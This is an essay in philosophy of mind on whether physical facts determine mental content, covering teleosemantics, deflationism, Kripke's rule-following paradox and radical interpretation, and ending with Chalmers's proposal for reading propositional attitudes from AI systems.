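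Almost every state does this for a huge number of conditions. Shea uses the task to narrow them down. He describes a rat that sees food from location L in a maze, works out a route and sets off. Cell R in the rat's brain, which fires at L, is part of this process. There is also a small black dot on the floor at L. Suppose that when R fires, the rat is at L 90 per cent of the time and next to a dot 95 per cent of the time.

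Shea would still say that R represents L. When the rat went in the right direction on earlier occasions, it reached food because it had started from L, and the food reinforced the whole routine. The dot is relevant only because it made it likely that the rat was at L. Similarly, volume tends to go with mass, but only mass tips a pair of scales. Earlier frogs survived because they swallowed flies, and the flies' black colour did not nourish them. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the relevant cause was a fly or a flying nutritious object.

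Other states contribute less directly. In one of Shea's examples, some states correlate with the colours of surfaces and others with motion in small areas. An animal's brain combines them into a state that correlates with the direction a whole object is moving. Only this direction directly explains why reaching for the object succeeded. Colour and local motion come in at an earlier stage, by explaining why the final state correlates with the direction. The contents of all these states must fit together in a single account of how the animal does its task, which constrains them much more than finding a correlation for each state separately would.

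Shea's other exploitable relation is structural correspondence. A map has it because distances between points on the map match distances on the ground. Such correspondences are as easy to find as Glauer's homomorphisms, so Shea counts only those the system uses. A rat's brain uses relations among its representations of places to work out routes, so these relations can represent how the places are arranged. He thinks relations among representations of colours represent nothing if the brain never uses them. This matters for the similarity maps psychologists draw, because a researcher can calculate the distance between two patterns of brain activity even if nothing in the brain depends on that distance.

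The property Shea identifies is complex, made up of correlations, computations and history. Egan warns that if a theory makes the relation between a state and its content too elaborate, we will no longer understand why that relation should determine content. Shea answers that these facts belong together because they jointly explain how animals succeed at their tasks. This is a good answer for the rat, but nobody has yet described the task that would determine the content of a concept like JUSTICE.

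### Explaining a whole family of contents

The long dispute about the frog concerns what a single state represents. The comparison with magnitudes suggests a more demanding test. We would not accept a theory of temperature that explained 20°C but not 21°C, and a theory of content should likewise explain many contents and how they relate to each other.

Teleosemantics does this better for honeybees than for frogs. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The angle between its dance and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the central run lasts roughly one second for each kilometre. As Shea explains the theory, a dance represents the location of nectar because other bees fly to that location, and hives have survived by finding nectar in this way. So a two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical means nectar is about two kilometres away, 40 degrees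 to the right of the sun. The same rule gives content to dances that no bee has yet performed, and explains why slightly different dances represent places that are close together.

These contents clearly have a measurable structure, although it consists of directions and distances, not amounts of meaning. A theory of human concepts would need rules for a much more varied set of contents. It would have to explain what Ines's thoughts that a horse is heavy and that a horse is wet have in common, and why the thought that the horse outweighs the dog differs from the thought that the dog outweighs the horse. Fodor's theory could assign a reference to each simple concept and use a grammar of thought to work out the rest, as chemists work out the valence of hydroxide from the valences of oxygen and hydrogen. But this would help only if he had explained the simple cases.

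In another respect the comparison makes the task easier, because scientists used both valences and thermometers before they could explain them. In 2013 Shea recommended that philosophers approach content in a similar way, starting from psychological explanations that already make successful predictions and then asking what properties contents must be for those explanations to work.

One of his examples is research on how people learn from rewards. Suppose Ines repeatedly chooses between two machines that sometimes pay out £1. In a simplified version of the leading theory, her brain keeps an estimate of what each machine will pay and updates it after every payment:

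new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payment − old estimate)

Suppose her estimate is 50p and the learning rate is 0.2. If the machine pays £1, the error is 50p and her estimate rises to 60p. If it then pays nothing, the error is −60p and her estimate falls to 48p. Rival theories can predict the same choices but assign different values to the steps in between. Neuroscientists therefore look for brain activity that rises and falls with the predicted values from trial to trial, and Shea reports that this approach has had considerable success. Neuroscientists can do this without agreeing on what makes the activity represent money.

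Shea expects different systems to have content for different reasons, correlation in some cases and structural correspondence in others. The example of temperature makes this pluralism less worrying. Radiation in a vacuum has a temperature even though there are no atoms there to have an average kinetic energy. Physicists treat this as the same quantity because it obeys the same laws, such as the law that heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. A pluralist about content could argue in the same way, but would have to find generalisations that hold for rats, bees and people.

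Starting from useful ascriptions also carries a risk. Field pointed out that we may have to reject a notion if we cannot find a physical basis for it. His example was the notion of having the same soul as someone who lived earlier, for which nobody seeks a chemical basis.

### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks scientists can keep ascribing content without ever finding a physical relation that determines it. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she divides their work into the theory proper and an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the theory with what we wanted to explain.

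The theory proper specifies a mathematical function that a mechanism computes. A device adds, for example, if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that the states paired with 2 and 3 cause the state paired with 5. Vision scientists describe part of the visual system as taking in the light intensity at each point of an image and computing how quickly it changes from point to point. The theory also includes facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as which of its states correlate with flies. Egan holds that this is enough to explain how the frog catches its food.

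Saying that the frog's state represents a fly adds a gloss, and the best gloss depends on what we are explaining. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* suggests "fly" for explaining the frog's role in its environment, "food" for explaining how the mechanism helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" for explaining how the mechanism works. If she is right, Millikan and Neander were choosing descriptions for different purposes rather than disagreeing about a fact.

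In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan extends this view to everyday reports of belief. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) reports that Egan adopts a version of the measurement analogy, on which a that-clause identifies a complex of causes in a person. Egan therefore accepts the ascription claim but denies that it requires a further property of having a certain content.

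She expects that if scientists succeed in explaining how we represent things, the notion of content will drop out of their theories. She compares content to the vital force that people used to believe in, which biochemists had no use for when they explained life by the behaviour of carbon-based molecules. But physicists still need temperature after explaining it, because it captures something important about vast numbers of molecules whose individual movements nobody could follow. Content would be more like temperature than the vital force if it figured in generalisations that we would miss by describing each mechanism separately.

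In reply to Egan, Shea argues that correlations may explain how an animal reliably brings about an outcome, but not why some outcomes count as successes. Explaining that requires the history of learning or selection that stabilised the behaviour, which is part of his account of content. He also denies that his account depends on anybody's interests, because whether flies or their colour kept frogs alive does not depend on who is asking.

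Both seem partly right. A builder may need a beam's length for one purpose and its mass for another, but this does not make either property less real. The frog's state could likewise have one real relation to specks and another to food. Our interests would then determine which relation we call its content, as Egan says, but they would not create the relations. This is enough for realism about the frog's content, though it gives up the assumption that the state has exactly one content.

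Orlandi is unpersuaded by Egan's argument for a similar reason. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends entirely on our purposes. The way the mechanism works and the environment it works in rule out many interpretations. Orlandi also asks why our ascriptions work. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out the state that makes them behave appropriately for rain, not one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. A realist can explain this by saying that the person really has a representation of the fact that it is raining.

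That explanation is plausible, but the success of the ascription does not prove it, since numbers identify weights without any such relation. Representation theorems explain why numbers can do this, and Egan needs a comparable account of that-clauses. In her *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, she suggests one like Matthews's, in which logical relations among the sentences we use to report beliefs model the causal processes that produce behaviour. Such an account faces the same demand for a full description of the states that the mapping pairs with those sentences.

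### Can neuroscientists do without content?

Another objection to Egan comes from how neuroscientists work. She is a realist about vehicles but not about the content they carry. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that researchers cannot identify the vehicles without assigning content. The brain's signals are numerous and confusing, so researchers first look for activity that correlates with something that interests them, such as the start of a cue or the direction of a movement. They provisionally treat the activity as representing that thing, then revise their ideas about both the vehicle and its content. They may decide that the timing of a cell's signals matters more than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells instead of one. Mace and Roskies conclude that placing content outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre.

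This shows that content is important for discovering mechanisms. But investigators also needed their sense of touch to develop the first thermometers, and touch has no place in the theory of heat. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe what some brain tissue does in purely causal terms. A commenter on Egan's summary raised a related objection, that even calling something a prey-catching mechanism involves interpreting it. Egan replied that scientists do start with such a description, but their explanation need not contain it.

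Shea devised an example that raises a more serious difficulty, because it concerns what the vehicles are and not just how we discover them. In the example, a device has two input screens and one output screen, all showing patches of light. The device divides each patch on the first input screen into as many parts as there are patches on the second, and each patch on the second into as many parts as there are patches on the first. It then joins the pieces in pairs, one from each screen.

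| | Number of patches | Total area |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 6 cm² |
| Second input | 3 | 9 cm² |
| Output | 6 | 15 cm² |

The device multiplies the numbers of patches and adds their areas. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns need, it is an adding machine, and every difference in area matters. If a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply, it is a multiplying machine, and only the number of patches matters. So which of its states count as different vehicles depends on the task. Egan could reply that the device really computes both functions, and that we choose whichever helps to explain what interests us. But then our interests would affect our choice of vehicles as well as contents. Mace and Roskies predict this sort of instability, and think Egan's view will become either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or realism about both.

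Scientific practice may not be uniform enough to settle the matter. In a discussion published by Middlebrooks (2025), the philosopher Luis Favela says that researchers in the cognitive sciences seem to use "representation" in very different ways. If some of them mean only that activity correlates with a stimulus, their success does not show that they need anything more than correlation. Better evidence of that need would come from explanations that depend on the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong, such as an explanation of why Ines, looking over the gate at dusk, fetches a carrot for a cow.

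### Price's two kinds of naturalism

Huw Price questions whether naturalists should look for semantic relations at all. Many of them ask where meaning, morality or the mind fits into the world science describes, which Price calls a placement problem. Shapiro (2022), in *Price's Subject Naturalism and Liberal Naturalism*, explains that Price distinguishes two kinds of naturalism. Object naturalists use science to study the things we talk about, and try to find a place for each. Subject naturalists use it to study us, as creatures who speak and think, and try to explain why we talk as we do.

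Price thinks that placement problems usually begin with words. We notice that people call actions good, ask what "good" refers to, and find nothing suitable in physics. This line of thought assumes what he calls representationalism. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, describes it as the idea that truth and reference are substantial relations between words or thoughts and things, and that these relations explain something. Price (2014) thinks the trouble arises when we raise the placement problem for words like "refers" and "true" themselves. Object naturalists need semantic relations to state the problem, but whether such relations exist is an empirical question.

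Content might not be identifiable with any physical property. Perhaps we have the word "true" because it usefully lets us say "Everything the vet said is true" without repeating it all. If a scientific account of language explained all our semantic words in this way, without mentioning any substantial relation between words and things, representationalism would be bad science. Price says in *Two Readings of Representationalism* that we would then be left with subject naturalism. There would be no physical property of reference to look for, and naturalists would have no reason to regret its absence.

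*Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* notes that philosophers have recently challenged Price's claim that object naturalism depends on representationalism. We can raise some placement problems without mentioning words. A chemist who asks what makes sodium combine with chlorine is asking about sodium, not about the word "valence". We can likewise ask what state of Ines makes her bend her knees before she lifts Bruno, without first assuming that the state refers to him.

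Price is right that we cannot assume the answer will involve such a relation. But an account of why we talk about beliefs has to explain why the talk is so useful. A nineteenth-century chemist could have said, correctly, that people used the word "valence" because it helped them predict which compounds would form, but that would not have explained why the predictions were correct. When we say that Ines thinks Bruno is heavy, we can predict how she will lift him, what she will say about him and which lead she will buy. To explain why such predictions succeed, we must mention something about Ines and her dealings with the dog, even if "refers" turns out to be the wrong word for it. Price's argument is also about human language, so it leaves open what to say about honeybees, which find nectar by following dances but have no word for truth.

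## Do the physical facts settle what a thinker means?

A balance can give the wrong weight for a dog only if the dog has a definite weight. Several philosophers have argued that meaning is not definite in this way. On their view, someone who knew every physical fact about Ines, including all her dealings with dogs, could not work out exactly what she means by "dog", because the facts fit more than one answer.

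### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and sees whether the speaker agrees. Even this takes guesswork, because the speaker answers "Evet" or "Yok" and the linguist has to work out which one means yes, perhaps by repeating the speaker's own remarks and noting the usual reply.

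Suppose whatever prompts English speakers to agree to "Rabbit?" also prompts the native speaker to agree to "Gavagai?". The word could still refer to rabbits, to attached rabbit parts, or to brief stages of rabbits' lives, since whenever one of these is in view the others are too. The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to rule out parts, because an ear is not a foot. But the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as", and then the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

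Quine thought that the same could happen throughout a language. Two translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still give very different translations of countless sentences, because a change in how one expression is translated would make up for a change in how another is. He thought that no fact beyond those dispositions made either manual the right one, so the problem was not that linguists had too little evidence to find it.

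Quine's conclusion depends partly on his limiting the linguist's evidence to how speakers respond to what they see and hear. He thought it inappropriate to look inside their heads. But if a speaker's visual system follows whole animals as they move and ignores the boundaries between their parts, that is some reason to prefer the translation "rabbit". An argument that reached the same conclusion even given every fact about the speaker would be more worrying.

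### 68 + 57

Saul Kripke published such an argument in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he was explaining Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

Suppose Ines has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her what 68 + 57 is, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" for a different function, called quaddition, which we can write as ⊕:

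- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5 to go on using the word as before. The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to find the fact about Ines that makes it false. All her past answers fit both functions. She could say that she learned the rule of counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps contained 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5.

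The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants Ines perfect access to every fact about her behaviour and her mind, so her memory is not in question. If she still cannot find a fact that singles out addition, no such fact exists. Kripke considers several candidates, including mental images, a special feeling of meaning plus, and Frege's senses. An image, like a rule, can be interpreted in more than one way. If Ines grasped a sense, we can ask what made it the sense of "plus" and not of "quus". If nothing fixed what she meant by "plus" in the past, nothing fixes what she means by it now, and the same goes for every other word.

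Scientists also must generalise from a limited number of observations. Nobody has put a mountain on a balance, and every weighing so far is consistent with a law under which weights stop adding up above a billion tonnes. Physicists prefer the simpler law, and whether they are right depends on how mountains behave. It is harder to say this about meaning, because the sceptic has already granted us all the facts about Ines, and it is unclear what else would make the simpler hypothesis true.

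Kripke's Wittgenstein tries to accommodate this result. On his view, we can still say that Jones means addition as long as Jones's answers mostly agree with ours. Saying so is useful because we would rather buy apples from a grocer who adds than from one who quadds. But the agreement condition is itself a rule for when we may properly say that someone means addition, and if there are no facts about what any rule requires, there are none about what this one requires.

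### Why dispositions seem not to help

An obvious answer to the sceptic is that Ines would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is just being disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke raised three problems for this view.

Dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so long that Ines would die before she could take them in. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and Ines's dispositions will then fit both functions equally well.

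A speaker's dispositions also include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "plus", then Smith means a function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and the answer is correct. A simple causal theory of content had the same problem with Ines's cow at dusk.

Finally, the meaning of a word seems to determine how people ought to use it, while a disposition concerns only how they will use it. If Ines means addition, she ought to say 125, even if she is tired and says 115. This also seems to separate meaning from physical magnitudes, since Bruno's weight explains what a scale will read but doesn't determine what anyone ought to do.

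### Boghossian's argument

In a later paper than the one on supervenience, *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) uses some of this material to argue that if only naturalistic facts (those we can state without mentioning meaning or intentions) determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. This conclusion is more modest than the sceptic's, which is that nobody means anything.

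He first argues that meaning addition cannot be the same thing as having a certain disposition. If Ines looks at 68 + 57 and feels inclined to say 125 but keeps quiet, she has that inclination partly because she means addition by "plus". If meaning addition were just that inclination, the inclination would have to explain itself. Mistakes are another difficulty. To discount them, we would have to describe conditions in which nobody who meant addition could go wrong, and these would differ between creatures. Humans add best when they are rested and the room is quiet, but other creatures could also mean addition and add best when they are short of sleep and surrounded by noise.

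A naturalist could accept all this and still hold that meaning supervenes on dispositions, so that two people with the same dispositions must mean the same thing. Boghossian thinks the problem of large numbers counts against even this weaker claim. Ines has no disposition to answer questions about numbers too large for her to take in, so her dispositions give no reason to count the sum, rather than 5, as the correct answer.

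If her dispositions make her mean addition anyway, then anyone else with those dispositions would mean addition too. Everybody's dispositions have limits, so the only way to mean quaddition by an undefined word would be to give answers that are wrong for quaddition even with small numbers. That is absurd, so no human being could mean quaddition by such a word. Boghossian finds this strange, and asks why our thoughts should "gravitate inexorably to the plus function" when everything about our dispositions fits other functions equally well.

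Adding more facts does not seem to help. Ines is disposed to check her work, but only for numbers she can handle. She has no causal contact with addition, which is an abstract object. She may defer to mathematicians, but they are finite too. The difficulty might extend beyond arithmetic. Even if the world contains only finitely many dogs, "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else, and a naturalist has to explain that as well.

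### Idealised dispositions

The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects have unlimited dispositions. A glass is disposed to break at infinitely many places, including near the star Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Ines is likewise disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, although she will not live long enough to show it.

Boghossian answers that the glass would break near Alpha Centauri without any change to the glass itself, but Ines would need a far larger brain and a much longer life. It is absurd to say that a Volkswagen Golf can overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley because it could if it were as powerful as a Ferrari. We also don't know what Ines would say with an enormous brain, since she might go mad or start to quadd.

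To allow for mistakes, Jared Warren (2020) proposes that Ines means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. This definition does not mention meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a different function but kept giving the sum by mistake would also satisfy these conditions. The objection seems weak for small numbers, because it is hard to see what could make someone's settled, clear-headed answers mistaken. It is more serious for numbers that Ines can never consider, since she gives no answers about them in any normal situation.

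C. B. Martin and John Heil offer a more promising reply, based on how she adds. They suggest that she already has everything she needs to add very large numbers, except the ability to take them in. When she adds on paper, she does the same thing to every column, however many there are. One part of her brain may embody this procedure while another limits how many digits she can remember. The limit would then be on her memory, not on the rule she follows.

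Boghossian replies that we cannot tell from a mechanism alone which rule it follows. In an example he takes from Edward Stabler, a wire carries pulses of electricity. If we let a number of pulses stand for that number, the wire computes the simplest function, which returns whatever number we put in. If the wire burns out after 57 pulses, we would normally say that it has stopped working. But an engineer could have wanted a device that stops after 57 pulses, and would then consider the wire faulty if it carried on. Which function the wire computes therefore depends on what counts as normal operation, and for machines the designer's intentions help to settle this. We cannot use intentions to explain what Ines means in the same way, because intentions have content too.

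This shows that a mechanism alone doesn't determine what counts as success. But some descriptions of Ines's mechanism are still better than others. To get 5 for large numbers, she would need something that detected large numbers and changed the answer, and we have no reason to think her brain contains it. So "an adder that eventually gives out" is a better description than "a quadder that eventually gives out". We still need to explain why what she means should match the better description.

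Biology might provide the missing standard. On a teleosemantic theory, if a mechanism's function is to add, it malfunctions when it gives out, even though nobody designed it. Boghossian doubts that this helps with large numbers. If none of our ancestors could think about a number, natural selection cannot have favoured one way of adding it over another. A defender could say that selection favoured the column-by-column procedure itself, which makes no exception for large numbers. But the defender is then again choosing the more uniform description of what selection favoured.

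### Does meaning prescribe anything?

Boghossian gives less weight to Kripke's point about how people ought to speak. When we call a use of a word incorrect, we may mean only that the speaker has applied it to something outside its extension, the class of things it is true of. If Ines tells a frightened child that a wolf is a dog, she has said something false, but perhaps she ought to have said it.

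An "ought" appears if we add an aim. Someone who wants to speak truly should call only dogs "dogs". But someone who wants a lift to keep working should not overload it, and we do not conclude from this that weight is normative. Daniel Whiting, by contrast, argues that meaning itself creates an obligation not to apply words incorrectly, though other reasons can outweigh that obligation. Claudine Verheggen takes a middle position. She holds that statements about what to do given an aim are essential to meaning but accidental to natural facts such as a thing's weight.

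Even if the concept of meaning is normative, the property of meaning something could still be natural, so normativity alone does not rule out a physical account. Boghossian draws a comparison with utilitarians, who can hold that an act's goodness consists in its promoting happiness while accepting that "good" and "promotes happiness" express different concepts. A physical account must still distinguish correct from incorrect uses, which is difficult because of the problems already raised about mistakes and large numbers.

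Someone who finds none of these replies convincing could say it is a basic fact that Ines means addition, one that no other facts determine. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning addition completely mysterious. Boghossian is sympathetic to this view of thoughts, though not of words. Physics also has basic properties, such as electric charge, so being basic is not a defect in itself. But physicists can state precise laws for charge, and nobody has comparable laws for meaning addition.

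### Davidson's thermometer

Even if the facts leave several interpretations open, this might be harmless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson agreed with Quine that there will always be rival interpretations of what a person says, with no objective way to decide between them. He extended the point to beliefs and desires, but he thought the rivals differ only as temperature scales do. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but having two scales doesn't mean there is no fact about how cold it is.

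Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes a similar example of Davidson's about how much someone values three options. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent these values, so do −17, −2 and 13, which we get by multiplying each of the first numbers by 15 and subtracting 32. Both sets put the middle option halfway between the others, and on an interval scale nothing else matters. Davidson held that indeterminacy of meaning, too, shows only "that certain apparent distinctions are not significant". Pietroski defends the comparison and adds that fixing all the physical facts would still leave some choice, since we can report the same motion of molecules in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

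A rule connects the two temperature scales, so we can convert a reading from one to the other without measuring the water again. Rawling objects that no such rule connects rival interpretations.

This seems to be true of some rivals but not of others. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy of reference from indeterminacy of truth, and asks whether each has a counterpart in measurement. For reference, we can construct a conversion rule. Suppose Ines talks about only three things, Bruno, Felix the cat and a suitcase, and that only Bruno and the suitcase are heavy. A rival interpretation replaces Bruno with Felix, Felix with the suitcase, and the suitcase with Bruno:

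| Ines's words | Usual interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bruno" | Bruno | Felix |
| "Felix" | Felix | The suitcase |
| "The suitcase" | The suitcase | Bruno |
| "is a dog" | Applies to Bruno | Applies to Felix |
| "is heavy" | Applies to Bruno and the suitcase | Applies to Felix and Bruno |

On the rival interpretation, "is heavy" applies to whatever replaces a heavy thing. "Bruno is heavy" is still true, because "Bruno" now refers to Felix, and Felix replaces Bruno, who is heavy. "Felix is heavy" is still false. In general, if r(x) is whatever replaces x, then x is heavy exactly when r(x) is one of the things that replace heavy things. So every sentence has the same truth value on both interpretations, and we can convert either into the other. If only the truth of whole sentences matters, the reference of "Bruno" is as much a matter of convention as the 32 in 32°F.

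Every temperature in Celsius has exactly one counterpart in Fahrenheit, but interpretations that disagree about what a person believes may not correspond in this way. Rawling imagines a hand movement that is a signal on one interpretation and only a scratch on another. The interpreter who sees a signal might credit the person with a belief that a friend is watching and a desire to warn the friend. On the other interpretation, the person may have no corresponding attitudes, so a conversion rule would have nothing to convert that belief and desire into.

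When we switch from feet to metres, the objects and the order of their lengths stay the same. Rawling thinks that rival interpretations of a person need share only the person's dispositions to move in certain ways. Beliefs would then be devices for summarising behaviour, which conflicts with Davidson's view that beliefs cause actions. In *Measuring the Mental*, Rogonyan (2016) defends Davidson against this reading and against Crane's objection about units. On Rogonyan's account, a sentence keeps its place in the pattern of the whole language even when two theories give it different truth conditions.

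A place in a pattern could play this role if someone specified the pattern and showed that both interpretations preserve it. Davidson's comparison works well for differences like the one in the table, but deeper differences need a conversion rule that he has not supplied. The comparison also doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. For two numbers that Ines can never grasp, the sentence that gives their sum is true if she means addition and false if she means quaddition. So the two interpretations differ in more than notation, unless reinterpreting her other words makes up for the difference.

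### Do some properties attract reference?

The rival interpretation in the table seems perverse because Bruno, and not Felix, usually causes Ines to say "Bruno". Putnam anticipated this sort of reply. He argued that if we add to our theory that a name refers to what causes our use of it, someone can reinterpret the word "causes" as well. But as the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, a condition on reference only has to hold, whether or not we accept a sentence that states it.

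David Lewis's answer to Putnam relied on such a condition, but one about naturalness rather than causes. Perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones in physics, such as charge, and other properties are more natural the more easily we can define them in fundamental terms. Lewis held that, other things being equal, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits the way people use it. "Green" therefore refers to green rather than grue. He gave Kripke's sceptic the same answer. Someone who adds keeps doing the same thing when the numbers get big, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or".

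Boghossian objects that this stretches the idea of naturalness. We can say that green things resemble one another more than grue things do, but he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. If "natural" just means whatever makes addition the function Ines means, Lewis has only named a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ines knows 125 fits what she means without first comparing how natural various functions are.

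Chalmers questions how far naturalness determines what words refer to. "Gold" refers to the element, not to a mixed class that also includes fool's gold. But people who know about fool's gold already say this themselves, which suggests that being a natural kind is part of what they take gold to be. Naturalness also matters less for some words than for others. If words always referred to the most natural candidate, "weight" would presumably refer to mass. And if naturalness could override the judgements of well-informed people, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about its borders. Schwarz's *Reference Magnetism* makes a similar point about colours. If redness attracted every colour word, "That book is blue" would mean that the book is red, although nobody would use or understand the sentence that way.

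Both conclude that naturalness mostly affects reference through what speakers have in mind. People use "tiger" for a more or less natural class of animals, so their use of the word already favours such a class. Chalmers allows naturalness a limited independent role when speakers are irrational, or when their dispositions don't settle what they mean, as with very large numbers. He also considers settling such cases by what a person ought to infer, which would bring normativity back.

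Natural properties exert no force on words, so "attraction" is only a metaphor for a rule that ranks interpretations. If naturalness could outweigh use, the rule would also have to specify how much fit with use to give up for a given gain in naturalness, and nobody has proposed such a rate. If naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations that fit use equally well, the rule only has to order them by naturalness.

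A tie-breaking rule of this kind may also avoid Boghossian's objection if we apply it to the mechanism in Ines's brain instead of to mathematical functions. A mechanism that treats every column alike is simpler, in an ordinary physical sense, than one with a switch for large numbers. We would still need a reason to think that meaning follows the simpler description, but that is a much smaller gap than the one the sceptic claimed to find.

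### Radical interpretation

"Radical interpretation" is Davidson's name for working out from scratch what someone means and thinks. Rawling illustrates it with two castaways who share no language and have to interpret each other from behaviour alone. They can do this only if each assumes that the other is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs about their surroundings. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson thought that nobody could interpret anyone without it.

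In 1974 Lewis described a version with better evidence. We know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what happens inside his head, and we have to "solve for the rest": his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Each result would state that Karl believes or desires a certain proposition, to a certain degree, at a certain time. Nobody knows this much about a human being, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can come close with an AI system, and he proposes a computational version of the project. It starts from the system's structure, internal activity, inputs and outputs, history and any relevant facts about its environment, and aims to log its most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will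 win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, since the same concepts occur in "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". To avoid debates about whether machines have minds, Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude that covers even a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

When Chalmers surveyed the available methods in January 2025, researchers could read some individual propositions but could not yet keep a log of this kind. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and could tell from its internal activity whether a particular square held a black piece. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Other researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it, but the change did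 not carry over to a prompt about which tower Rome has. Chalmers thinks a combination of information and use probably makes such a reading correct. The state should correlate with what it represents and should guide what the system does in a suitable way. The Othello reading does well on both counts. He says information helps less with concepts such as addition, and use often leaves their content indeterminate. So complete access to a network that adds would not by itself refute Kripke's sceptic, who granted Ines all the facts from the start. But it would let researchers check whether the network has a separate procedure for large numbers.
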